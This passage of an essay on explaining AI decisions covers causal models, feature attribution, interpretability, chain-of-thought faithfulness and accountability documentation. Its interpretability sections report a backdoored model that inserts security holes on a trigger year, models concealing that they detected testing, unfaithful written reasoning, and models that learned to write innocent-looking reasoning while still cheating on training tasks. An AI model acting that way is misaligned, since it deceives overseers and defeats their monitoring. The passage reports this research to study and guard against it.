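He is right about this, but somebody has to notice that the question is different before testing begins. Developers usually test a predictive model on records kept out of its training. Asthmatics in those records would also have gone to intensive care and survived, so the model would pass. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice would reveal the error, but only because too many asthmatics would die. A physician who knew why asthmatics did so well could prevent those deaths by spotting the problem beforehand.

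*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking accuracy after release can also fail to reveal harm. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that when everyone was treated, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing ones lived for six months (these numbers are invented). Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 25 per cent. The model now separates the two groups better than before, so a hospital that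 monitored only this would miss the harm.

They also show that, in the simple setting they analyse, a model is useless for making decisions if its predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start to act on it, because the continued match means that acting on the predictions has not changed any patient's chances.

### Replies to London

Hatherley and colleagues accept that medicine's reliance on unexplained drugs is a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether, but they think interpretable systems can be better for patients even when they are less accurate. Doctors may ignore a system they do not understand, and patients then don't benefit from its accuracy. Research on "algorithmic aversion" has found that experts often keep rejecting an algorithm's advice after seeing it perform well, especially if it seems opaque. Some doctors also care less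 about accuracy than London assumed. One pathologist in a study Hatherley and colleagues cite wanted software to point out suspicious areas but planned to judge them personally, so the software did not have to be very accurate.

They add that designers may not have to give up much accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models can match neural networks on data with naturally meaningful features, which are common in medicine. The pneumonia records offer some support. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues' readable model ranked patients slightly better than the two less readable methods they tested, though neither was a neural network.

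Part of this reply is compatible with London's proposal. If doctors ignore an opaque system, a trial that counts deaths will show no benefit, and by London's standard the hospital should not use it. Hatherley and colleagues also defend readable models, which are not the same as causal explanations. A doctor who could follow every step of the pneumonia model would still find that it counts asthma as lowering the risk of death. Hatherley and colleagues come closer to Swartout when they complain that research on explaining AI has neglected justification, an account of why a judgement is good.

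Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, praises London for insisting on outcomes that matter to patients but questions the analogy with drugs. If a drug works in a trial that included all the relevant kinds of patients, doctors often assume it will work elsewhere, although philosophers dispute how far this assumption is justified. Machine learning models are more fragile. A model may do worse at another hospital in the same city because the patients or cameras differ or because staff label data differently. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than expert ophthalmologists during development, but it could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

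Grote also objects that London's view leaves doctors with little to do except defer to the system, which makes it harder for them to share decisions with patients. He adds that good average performance does not guarantee that a system is reliable in a particular case. Other philosophers, including Ratti and Graves, have tried to strengthen the general approach. Ratti and Graves examine the risks of error at each stage of building and testing a model.

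This does not fully restore Swartout's demand. Grote admits that medical knowledge is often too incomplete to tell whether a model has found a cause or a coincidence. He prefers models that combine neural networks with interpretable parts, such as one for reading mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Still, his objection shows that a trial at one hospital is weak evidence about another unless someone can say which differences between them matter.

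### When designers need a causal account

It is reasonable to demand causal knowledge from designers when a system's outputs guide interventions. Software that detects diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina needs only P(Y | X), because the disease is already present or absent. Software that helps decide who gets a hospital bed requires causal knowledge, because the decision changes the outcome. The sepsis alarm is a less clear case. It looks like a diagnostic tool, but nurses have limited time, so a patient with a low score may wait longer for attention. Its designers should therefore know what happens to patients with low scores once a hospital starts to rely on the alarm, which they can learn from a trial without being able to explain sepsis.

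Causal knowledge also matters when conditions change. The alarm, for example, associates antibiotic orders with sepsis. If the hospital began giving antibiotics to everyone who arrived with a fever, the orders would no longer be good evidence of what doctors suspected, and the alarm's scores would become less reliable. To warn the hospital before errors appeared, a designer would need to understand why the association existed, not just know that the alarm had done well in tests.

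Sometimes a system's predictions affect the outcomes it is predicting. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that uses a model to help decide who can have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10 per cent, which might include people who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients may then die because they no longer get ECMO, which makes the prediction look right. The hospital might also never find out if the technology later improved enough to help them.

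Finally, designers have less excuse for lacking a causal account in fields that already have a good theory. The braking distance of a car travelling at speed v is roughly v²/(2μg), where μ measures the grip of its tyres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, that is about 29 metres on a dry road with a μ of 0.7, and about 58 metres if rain halves the grip. A firm that developed an automatic braking system entirely on dry roads could hardly claim that nobody understood why it failed to stop in time on wet ones. London's argument does not apply to this firm, because it covers only cases where the theory is missing.

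The amount of theory also varies within medicine. Swartout's program could explain its advice about potassium because physiologists had worked out how potassium affects the heart. Much less is known about sepsis, so it would be unreasonable to expect the alarm's designers to give such an explanation in every case. They can still say which parts of their account are well established and which are guesses.

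### What causal machine learning can deliver

Where nobody has run a trial, designers can try to estimate effects from existing records. Causal machine learning adapts prediction methods to this task. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods can estimate how much a treatment helped a population or would help patients with particular characteristics. They can also use scans and doctors' notes, which traditional statistical methods do not handle well.

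A simple method is to train one model on patients who had the treatment and another on patients who did not, then subtract one prediction from the other. On the invented pneumonia figures, this would show that intensive care reduces mortality by 15 percentage points for asthmatics and by 8 for other patients. An error in either model carries over into the difference. Tjandra and colleagues note that methods that estimate the effect directly in a second step are often more robust.

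All these methods depend on assumptions about how patients came to get the treatment. One is overlap, which requires that patients of every kind had some chance of being in either group. If doctors had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, there would be nobody to compare them with. Even if doctors had sent 95 per cent, the records of 1,000 asthmatics would include only 50 who went without it, and an estimate based on the 10 or so deaths among them would be very uncertain.

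Another is the assumption of no unobserved confounding, which Tjandra and colleagues say is impossible to verify from such records. Analysts can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn their result, but they cannot show that none exists. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) studies hepatitis C treatment in people who also have HIV. It explains that under a version of this assumption, doctors and patients either could not predict how well the treatment would work for a particular patient any better than the recorded characteristics do, or did not act on what they knew. This is a strange assumption to make about experienced doctors, because their job is partly to notice what the records leave out.

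The treatment must also be the same for everyone who gets it, and treating one patient must not affect another's outcome. Intensive care could easily break both conditions. Some patients need a ventilator while others need only close observation, and a hospital with few beds may have to turn one patient away to admit another.

More powerful prediction models do not remove these assumptions. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) presents a new version of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and cites studies in which TabPFN did especially well as a component of several of these methods. But those results were for settings without unobserved confounding, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have recently questioned how often that assumption holds and whether anyone can check it.

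It is also hard to tell whether an estimate is right. Developers can check an ordinary prediction against what happened, but no patient both receives and goes without the same treatment, so nobody can observe the true effect and compare it with the estimate. Tjandra and colleagues recommend indirect checks, such as running the analysis on a made-up treatment that cannot have had any effect and checking whether one appears. They conclude that researchers should treat the results as hypotheses to test in trials or against what is known about how the body works. Such an estimate could give a designer good reason to suspect that the asthma pattern is dangerous, but it would not be enough to show that a system is safe for deciding who gets a bed.

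Even reliable estimates are difficult to build into a system. *DoAtlas-1* (2026) points out that researchers rarely report causal estimates in a standard form or compile them for use in decision-support software. A team building a modern equivalent of Swartout's domain model would have to assemble much of it study by study, and decide each time whether the study's patients were similar enough to its own.

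## Tracing an output to the model's inputs and internals

The physician's explanation of the missed sepsis alarm could be medically sound even if the network did not use the woman's pulse. To find out what lowered her score, the designers have to examine the model. They can build a model simple enough to read or, if they have an opaque one, measure how its output depends on its inputs or try to trace the calculation inside it. If it is a language model, they can also read its written reasoning. These methods support claims of very different strength.

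### Models simple enough to read

Babic and Cohen's (2023) *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* describes a law school that admits students by formula. The school divides an applicant's admission test score by 100, divides her average university grade by 2, and admits her if the sum is above 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 160 and an average of 3.6 gets 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4, so the school refuses her. The school can tell her exactly why, and she can check the sum herself. It can also tell her that a test score just over 170 or an average just over 3.8 would have got her in.

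Rudin wants designers to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, and she doubts that readable models have to be less accurate. She points out that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. Babic and Cohen add that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the explanation has to be wrong about some cases.

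Rudin's evidence on accuracy includes a comparison with COMPAS, the program that American courts use to predict reoffending. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules predicted reoffending about as well. She also argues more generally that for many tasks, a large number of different models are about equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can read.

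This is a reason to look for a readable model, but one may not exist. Babic and Cohen observe that nobody could use a formula with 10,000 inputs to plan an application, and that the inputs to an image model are pixels, which mean nothing individually. They propose that designers use a readable model unless they have evidence that an opaque one is more suitable. For organ allocation and criminal justice, they think the law might reasonably require a readable model even if it is somewhat less accurate.

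*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a compromise called the concept bottleneck model. Designers force the network to estimate concepts they have chosen and to compute its output from those estimates. A sepsis alarm of this kind might first estimate whether the patient has an infection and whether her blood pressure is falling. A nurse could then see which estimate was wrong. But the model becomes less accurate if the designers leave out a concept that matters. Newer versions recover the accuracy by passing along extra information that people cannot read.

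### Dividing a score among the inputs

Designers who already have an opaque model often use feature attribution, which divides responsibility for an output among the inputs. A popular method called SHAP borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 for sharing out what a team has earned. Each member gets the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP, the inputs are the members and the model's output is the earnings. The share of input i is

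φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. The number of inputs in S is |S|. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from a baseline, which is a person or group chosen for comparison.

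Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt to estimate the risk that a borrower will not repay. An applicant who earns €24,000 and owes €18,000 gets a risk of 0.90, and the bank refuses everyone above 0.60. An analyst at the bank first takes as the baseline a typical customer, who earns €48,000 and owes €4,000. She then repeats the exercise with a low-income customer, who earns €27,000 and owes €5,000. These invented figures show the model's output for each combination:

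| Values taken from the applicant | Baseline: typical customer | Baseline: low-income customer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With two inputs, each of the fractions in the formula is ½. Against the typical customer, the shares are

income: ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.35

debt: ½ × (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25

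They add up to 0.60, the difference between the applicant's risk and the typical customer's. The bank could report that her low income was the main reason for the refusal. Against the low-income customer, the shares are

income: ½ × (0.55 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.075

debt: ½ × (0.80 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.55) = 0.325

The applicant, the model and the decision are the same, but debt now counts for more than four times as much as income. Both calculations are correct. The typical customer earns twice as much as the applicant, so that comparison emphasizes her income. Comparing her with the low-income customer, who earns only slightly more than she does, emphasizes her debt instead. A bank that feared a complaint about its treatment of poorer people could choose the low-income customer as the baseline and truthfully report that debt was the main reason. An applicant therefore needs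 to know which baseline the bank used to understand its explanation.

Another common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies that are more like the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME uses no baseline, but someone has to decide how quickly a copy's influence should fall as it becomes less like the original, and that decision can change the weights.

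Attribution also leaves out how the model uses an input. A designer may learn that a patient's pulse lowered the sepsis score without learning whether the network used it as a sign of health or as a clue to which drugs the patient takes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that some attribution methods hardly respond to changes in a model's parameters. If a method gives much the same explanation after someone scrambles the weights, the explanation cannot reflect what the model learned.

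### What would have reversed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. To find one, software searches for the record most similar to an applicant's for which the model decides differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended the method as a way to help people understand, contest and change decisions about them, and it does not require a firm to disclose its model.

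In the loan example, the applicant's risk would have been 0.40 if she had earned €48,000 with the same debt, and 0.50 if she had owed €4,000 with the same income. Either change would have got her the loan, so the bank could give her at least two true explanations, each implying a different way to qualify. Which change is "closer" to her present situation depends on how the designers weigh a euro of income against a euro of debt.

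The number of possible explanations grows sharply with the number of inputs. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual in a standard set of German credit records with 20 inputs per person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the explanations generated from one model still worked on another model that had reached the same decision.

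Unlike a feature's share of a score, a counterfactual is easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can enter the altered record and see whether the decision changes. But this test only shows how the model behaves. It can show that a higher income would lower the applicant's score, but not whether it would make her more likely to repay, which is a causal question like the one the pneumonia researchers faced. The explanation may also go out of date if the bank retrains the model before she applies again.

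### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial situations, where the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have conflicting interests. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, wants the refusal to stand, while the applicant may want to challenge it. The bank can choose among many plausible explanations, and nobody can show that it chose the wrong one. By contrast, a company that makes software for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want the software to work, so the company will look for the most helpful explanation.

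They identify four choices that give the bank this freedom: the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and, for some methods, the reference data that serve as the baseline. In one experiment, they applied four methods to the same model and person's record. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the 12 inputs, while DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. In an experiment on diabetes records, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for the two models even for a person about whom they agreed.

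Bordt and colleagues trained a model on breast cancer records to 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on random labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so an inspector would have had little reason to find the accurate model's explanations reassuring.

They also argue that checking an explanation makes it redundant. To check whether the bank's explanations match its model, an examiner has to be able to run the model. But then she can test the model directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates for men and women on records she chooses, and she no longer needs the explanations.

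These experiments show what a bank could do but don't measure how often banks do it. A regulator could also remove some of the choices by prescribing a method, its settings and a baseline. Bordt and colleagues accept that sensible settings exist in some cases and that tests can exclude unreasonable methods. They reply that the firm would still choose the model, and that an examiner would struggle to object to one accurate model in favour of another. This is true, but a fixed baseline would still stop the bank in the loan example from trying several baselines and reporting the one it liked best. The argument that explanations are redundant applies only to examiners who can run the model. An applicant usually cannot, so the explanation may be all she has, and she has no way to check it.

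Babic and Cohen object to post-hoc explanations on legal and moral grounds. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design" and compare them to the work of an imaginary court clerk. After a judge refuses a prisoner parole, the clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school-leaving diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that lacking one was the reason. The clerk has found a pattern but does not know why the judge refused parole. If those granted parole had all worn blue T-shirts, that would have fitted the decisions equally well. The prisoner may now spend a year on a diploma that makes no difference, and lawyers may challenge a rule that the judge never applied.

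Babic and Cohen make the same point about the law school, supposing that it uses a neural network and explains it with a straight-line approximation. The line would tell an applicant with a test score of 175 that an average grade of about 3.0 was enough, but the network requires 3.4. A defender of LIME would say that this line was fitted to applicants near the middle and that she should have one fitted to applicants like her. Babic and Cohen answer that the school would then give different applicants inconsistent formulas. This answer is less convincing, because a curve has different slopes at different points. Two local explanations can both be correct if the school states the range over which each one holds and presents neither as its admission rule.

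The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield rejects the demand that the reasons given for a decision be the ones that actually produced it. Babic and Cohen report her view that people who ask about a decision want to know whether it was justified under the community's rules. On this view, a bank may explain a refusal by citing any legitimate reason that fits the case, such as a low credit score, even if the refusal had another cause. Mathilde Cohen has similarly argued that judges seldom have to state their actual reasons for a decision.

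Babic and Cohen reply with the case of a judge who cites lack of remorse to give Black defendants longer sentences but never cites it against white defendants. Each sentence has an acceptable reason, but the judge is still discriminating. They add that the law tolerates unstated motives in judges because people cannot reliably report their own, but that designers lack this excuse because they could have used a model whose workings anyone can read.

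Hadfield is right that knowing what caused a decision does not establish whether it was defensible. But a forum also cannot rely on acceptable reasons alone, as the example of the judge shows. The discrimination can be detected only by comparing many of the judge's sentences. That comparison is closer to the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend than to an explanation of any single sentence.

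### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network turns its inputs into an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that testing outputs may not be enough, because two models can give identical answers in every test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that will fail when conditions change.

One simple technique is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads some piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Later work found that probes could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99, where 1 is perfect,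 but detecting it did not remove the behaviour either. In general, a probe shows only that information is present in a network. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to alter or remove it and see whether the output changes.

Circuit tracing aims to explain a single output more fully. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) outlines the procedure. Researchers build a replacement model that approximates parts of the original using a larger number of "features", which are easier to interpret and only a few of which are active at a time. They run a prompt through it and draw a graph of the active features, with an arrow wherever one contributes to another or to the output. Each contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection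 of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Because the graph describes the replacement model, its accuracy as an account of the original depends on how closely the two models match.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this technique to study how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined calculating features with features that work like a lookup table, for example for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The internal evidence contradicted this description, so it is useful to anyone who might otherwise have relied on the description.

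Doing this is much harder for the outputs that forums ask about. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit may capture only part of the computation, and many extracted features may play no causal role. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed analyses are of small models or narrow tasks, and that the automated methods needed for larger models are somewhat less causally reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that nobody can yet reliably explain the outputs of general-purpose models, which have billions or trillions of parameters. It contrasts these models with systems in mature safety-critical industries, which often must meet numerical reliability standards. It also says that the lack of understanding makes it harder to assign liability for harm.

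The leading laboratories have lowered their aims accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to research that directly solves particular problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to concentrate on understanding networks completely, but now puts more effort into monitoring models and finding the causes of specific incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know which features of the situation drove the model's decision, and they can make progress on that without understanding the whole network.

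*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which turns activations into English. The researchers train two copies of the model under study, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

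The training directly rewards a description only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. If a designer showed a court such a description without a similar check, it would be plausible, but its accuracy would be unknown.

The words researchers choose for internal patterns can also mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic compared a set of patterns in Claude, the "J-space", to one theory of conscious thought, and used the analogy to develop a new interpretability technique. According to *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026), many readers thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious.

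*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that too little interpretability research leads to decisions outside the field. At a 2025 workshop on this problem, reviewers marked 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers as not actionable enough. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depended on something clinically relevant, but the research may show only that layers 7 and 9 of the network interact. Most methods also require access to a model's weights and activations, which the makers of the most powerful models often withhold. An outside examiner may therefore have to rely on the designer for both the evidence and the explanation.

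### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model advising a hospital might list a patient's symptoms, consider sepsis, dismiss it and recommend observation. This resembles the account a doctor would give an inquiry. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought often differs from the computation that produced the answer.

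Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for written reasoning to be faithful. Each step must make a difference to the answer. The answer must depend on the steps, not on something unstated. The text must include every important cause of the answer. The reasoning must also be sound. The last condition is odd, because a model may reason badly, and an inspector would then want an accurate record of the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues admit that soundness is not strictly necessary, but they also describe the four conditions as jointly necessary.

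Researchers often test for faithfulness by adding a suggested answer to the prompt and counting how often a model that follows the suggestion mentions it in its reasoning. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Another study found 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same training in reasoning. The 20-point gap between the two DeepSeek-R1 results suggests that they depend heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

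In other tests, researchers delete a step from the model's reasoning. A model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after they removed the line "144 = 12 × 12", so the answer did not depend on that line. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the step may have mattered or the edited text may have been unlike anything the model would normally write.

Many researchers rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025 and had the language model GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 217 papers (21.7 per cent), a central claim depended on the written steps being a true account of the model's computation. The proportion was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), though these samples were small.

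The models in the hint studies are now old, and written reasoning appears to be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Defenders of chain of thought reply that on difficult tasks a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, which makes the text part of the computation. Researchers have read this text and caught models cheating on their training tasks. But when researchers also used this monitoring to set the training rewards, the models learned to write innocent-looking text and kept cheating.

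Another reply is that the standard is too strict because people also rationalise. Barez and colleagues answer that a forum can check a person's story against documents and other direct evidence, while readers often accept a chain of thought without checking it. They also note that researchers may freely inspect a model's activations but not a person's thoughts. Written reasoning therefore seems better for raising suspicions than for removing them. Designers have good reason to investigate if a model writes that it is giving less weight to a patient's symptoms because of her age, but the absence of any mention of her age is only weak evidence that it played no part.

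### Testing an explanation of the missed alarm

The engineer in the sepsis case suspected that the network gave the woman a low score because nobody had ordered antibiotics. The designers can test this by adding an order to her record, changing nothing else, and running the network again. If the score rises from 22 to 41, they have shown that an order would have taken her past the threshold of 30. They could then repeat the test on thousands of past records to find out whether the alarm regularly misses patients whom no doctor yet suspects of having an infection. If the woman's score hardly moves, they can drop the hypothesis and look for another cause. Orgad and colleagues stress that even partial insight into a model is valuable because it can rule out explanations and guide a repair.

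This test only partly explains her score. A faster pulse or a higher temperature might also have taken it past 30, and identifying which of these absences was the "main" reason requires choosing a baseline. The altered record may also be unrealistic. Doctors who order antibiotics for a suspected infection usually order blood tests too, so a record with the drugs but no tests may be unlike any in the network's training data. The network's response to such a record could be a poor guide to how it scores real patients.

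The reason for a complicated model's decision is the whole calculation, and no short summary of it is the only correct one. Bordt and colleagues say, less accurately, that the decision has no unique true reason. If the designers find that an antibiotic order would have triggered the alarm, they can therefore tell the family so, but not that the missing order was the only explanation.

The designers can make a stronger claim to an inspector, who is more likely to ask whether the alarm has a fault than why it gave one woman a score of 22. They can answer the question about a fault by testing the alarm across thousands of records, provided they choose the records and the comparison before they see the results and also report the tests that found nothing.

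## Explaining how a system was built, tested and run

Tests on thousands of records might show an inspector that the sepsis alarm tends to miss patients for whom nobody has ordered antibiotics. The inspector would then want to know why the designers used antibiotic orders as an input, whether they looked for this fault before release, and who decided that the alarm was good enough. The inspector would need the designers' files for this, if anyone kept them, because nobody can read the answers in the network's weights.

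### Describing choices and justifying them

In 2022 Ratti and Graves responded to London's proposal that designers should validate medical AI for specific uses. They agreed that testing is essential but objected to his comparison of AI to drugs. A drug acts directly on the patient, whereas an AI system is an instrument that helps a doctor, like a stethoscope or a scanner. They argued that a regulator judging an instrument should look at how its makers designed it for its purpose as well as how it performs. Machine learning developers seldom document their design process, so Ratti and Graves treated it as a second black box.

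They started from a 2019 discussion paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration asked developers to follow "good machine learning practices" but said little about what these were. Their scheme divides the work into six stages: choosing the problem, acquiring data, preparing the data, developing the model, validating it for clinical use, and deploying and monitoring it. At each stage, developers should describe what they did and justify the choices that affect how well the system serves its purpose. For example, a description might record that a network has four layers, and a justification would add whether the developers had compared other sizes or simply accepted the software's default.

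Ratti and Graves argued that the data never settle all of these choices, so developers also rely on values, meaning their views about what makes a system desirable. A developer who discards incomplete records from poor districts gets cleaner data, but the resulting model may work less well for the people who live there. Even the choice of an accuracy measure involves values. Suppose the sepsis alarm monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. It alerts nurses to 150 patients, including 30 of the 50. Then

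sensitivity (the share of septic patients it flags): 30 / 50 = 60%

specificity (the share of other patients it leaves alone): 830 / 950 = 87%

precision (the share of alerts that are correct): 30 / 150 = 20%.

A hospital that is told only the 87 per cent figure may expect few false alarms, although four out of five alerts are false. All three figures are correct. Ratti and Graves held that no technical rule determines which one developers should aim for, so they have to justify their choice by the system's purpose and the harm each kind of error does.

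They also claimed that only thorough documentation could have revealed the problem with the pneumonia model, but Caruana's team noticed it in a readable model. Documentation could have helped even without a readable model. A developer who had to justify using death records to decide who needs a hospital bed would have had to consider the care those patients had received.

Ratti and Graves acknowledged that their scheme is written as if one person made every choice, whereas in practice several people negotiate. This is a significant gap for accountability, because if a file explains why the alarm uses antibiotic orders but not who approved using them, the forum has nobody to question.

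### Explanations for doctors and for the public

Doctors on a ward cannot read the long documentation that a regulator can demand. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes "institutional explanations", which give medical staff reasons to rely on a system in their own work. These cover what the designers were trying to achieve, how doctors helped to shape the system, where it is unreliable and when it will be tested again. The paper draws on Nissenbaum's point that surgical patients accept a consent form because they already trust the training, licensing and peer review behind the surgeon, and that the form could not create this trust. Similarly, accuracy scores reassure only people who have some reason to trust those who produced them.

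One of their examples is a friend who had been through gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors urged her to have another round because a system predicted that it would make the cancer much less likely to return. They could not tell her how the system was trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, which factors it had used or when it was last evaluated. This is only an anecdote, but most of the missing information was procedural, and the designers could have supplied it without being able to interpret the model.

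An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an Epic algorithm that predicted which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives, since hospitals had little else to go on. Eight months later, the virus had mutated, a wider range of people had caught it, and doctors knew far more about treating it. The original reasons for relying on the algorithm were no longer good enough. An explanation for staff should therefore include the date of the next audit.

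Loi, Ferrario and Viganò proposed "design publicity", which is meant for a wider audience, including the people a system affects. Designers would disclose the system's goals and values, how they turned these into something a computer can calculate, how well the result performs, and how they keep its outputs consistent over time. Designers easily neglect consistency. If a classifier for skin lesions labels a mole suspicious a year after labelling it harmless, the patient needs to know whether the mole has changed or the company has retrained the software. Ferrario later suggested giving patients a history of older versions' results for the same lesion.

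### Purposes, records, logs and assurance cases

All three proposals depend on evidence collected while the system is built and used, and four instruments provide most of it.

| Instrument | Question it answers | Example from the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose and objective | What is the system for, and what did its designers train it to predict? | The purpose is to find patients who need urgent treatment. The objective is to predict whom the hospital will bill for sepsis. |
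| Data and test records | What did the designers use to train the system, and how did they look for faults? | The source and dates of the patient records, the patients left out, and separate results for patients without antibiotic orders |
| Event log | What happened in a particular case? | The version of the model, the woman's data, her score of 22, the threshold of 30 and the absence of an alert |
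| Assurance case | Why does anyone believe the system is safe enough to use here? | An argument from tests and hospital procedures to a claim about safety |

Stating a system's purpose and its objective together lets readers see the difference between them. If a model is meant to find patients who need treatment for sepsis but is trained to predict who will be billed for it, someone has to argue that the two are close enough.

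An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about safety. Industries such as nuclear power and railways used them long before machine learning. The designers begin with a specific claim, then divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly. For the alarm, the main claim might be that it is safe to use on adults in this emergency department with a threshold of 30. The supporting claims could be these:

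- The alarm flags 60 per cent of patients with sepsis. The evidence is a test on the hospital's own records from last year.
- Patients with low scores still get the usual checks. The evidence is a month of observing nurses.
- The hospital will notice if the alarm gets worse. The evidence is a monthly comparison with diagnoses, and a named doctor who can switch the alarm off.

An inspector can challenge any of these without understanding the network. The 60 per cent figure depends on the diagnoses in last year's records, and if staff missed some cases, the alarm's true performance may be worse. A month of observation may also be too short, since nurses could start treating a low score as reassurance once they are used to the alarm. After such a challenge, the designers have to find better evidence or make a weaker claim.

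### Proving that a secret rule was followed

A firm can alter its documents after the event, and it may want to keep its decision rule secret. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use cryptography to address both problems. They want to let people verify "procedural regularity", which means that an authority made its decisions by consistently applying an announced set of rules.

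They argue that publishing the source code would not achieve this. Few people can read code, and the code of a machine learning system reveals the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. Even someone who understood the rule would not know whether the authority had used it in her case. Disclosure can also do harm, for instance by helping tax cheats avoid an audit.

Let f be the rule, x a person's data and y the decision. The scheme then has four steps:

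1. Before it decides any cases, the operator computes a commitment to f and publishes it, perhaps in a newspaper. A commitment is a string of data that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out f from it, and the operator cannot later produce a different rule that matches it.
2. When a case arises, the operator computes y = f(x) and publishes commitments to x and y as well.
3. The operator adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement is that the rule in the first commitment, applied to the data in the second, gives the decision in the third.
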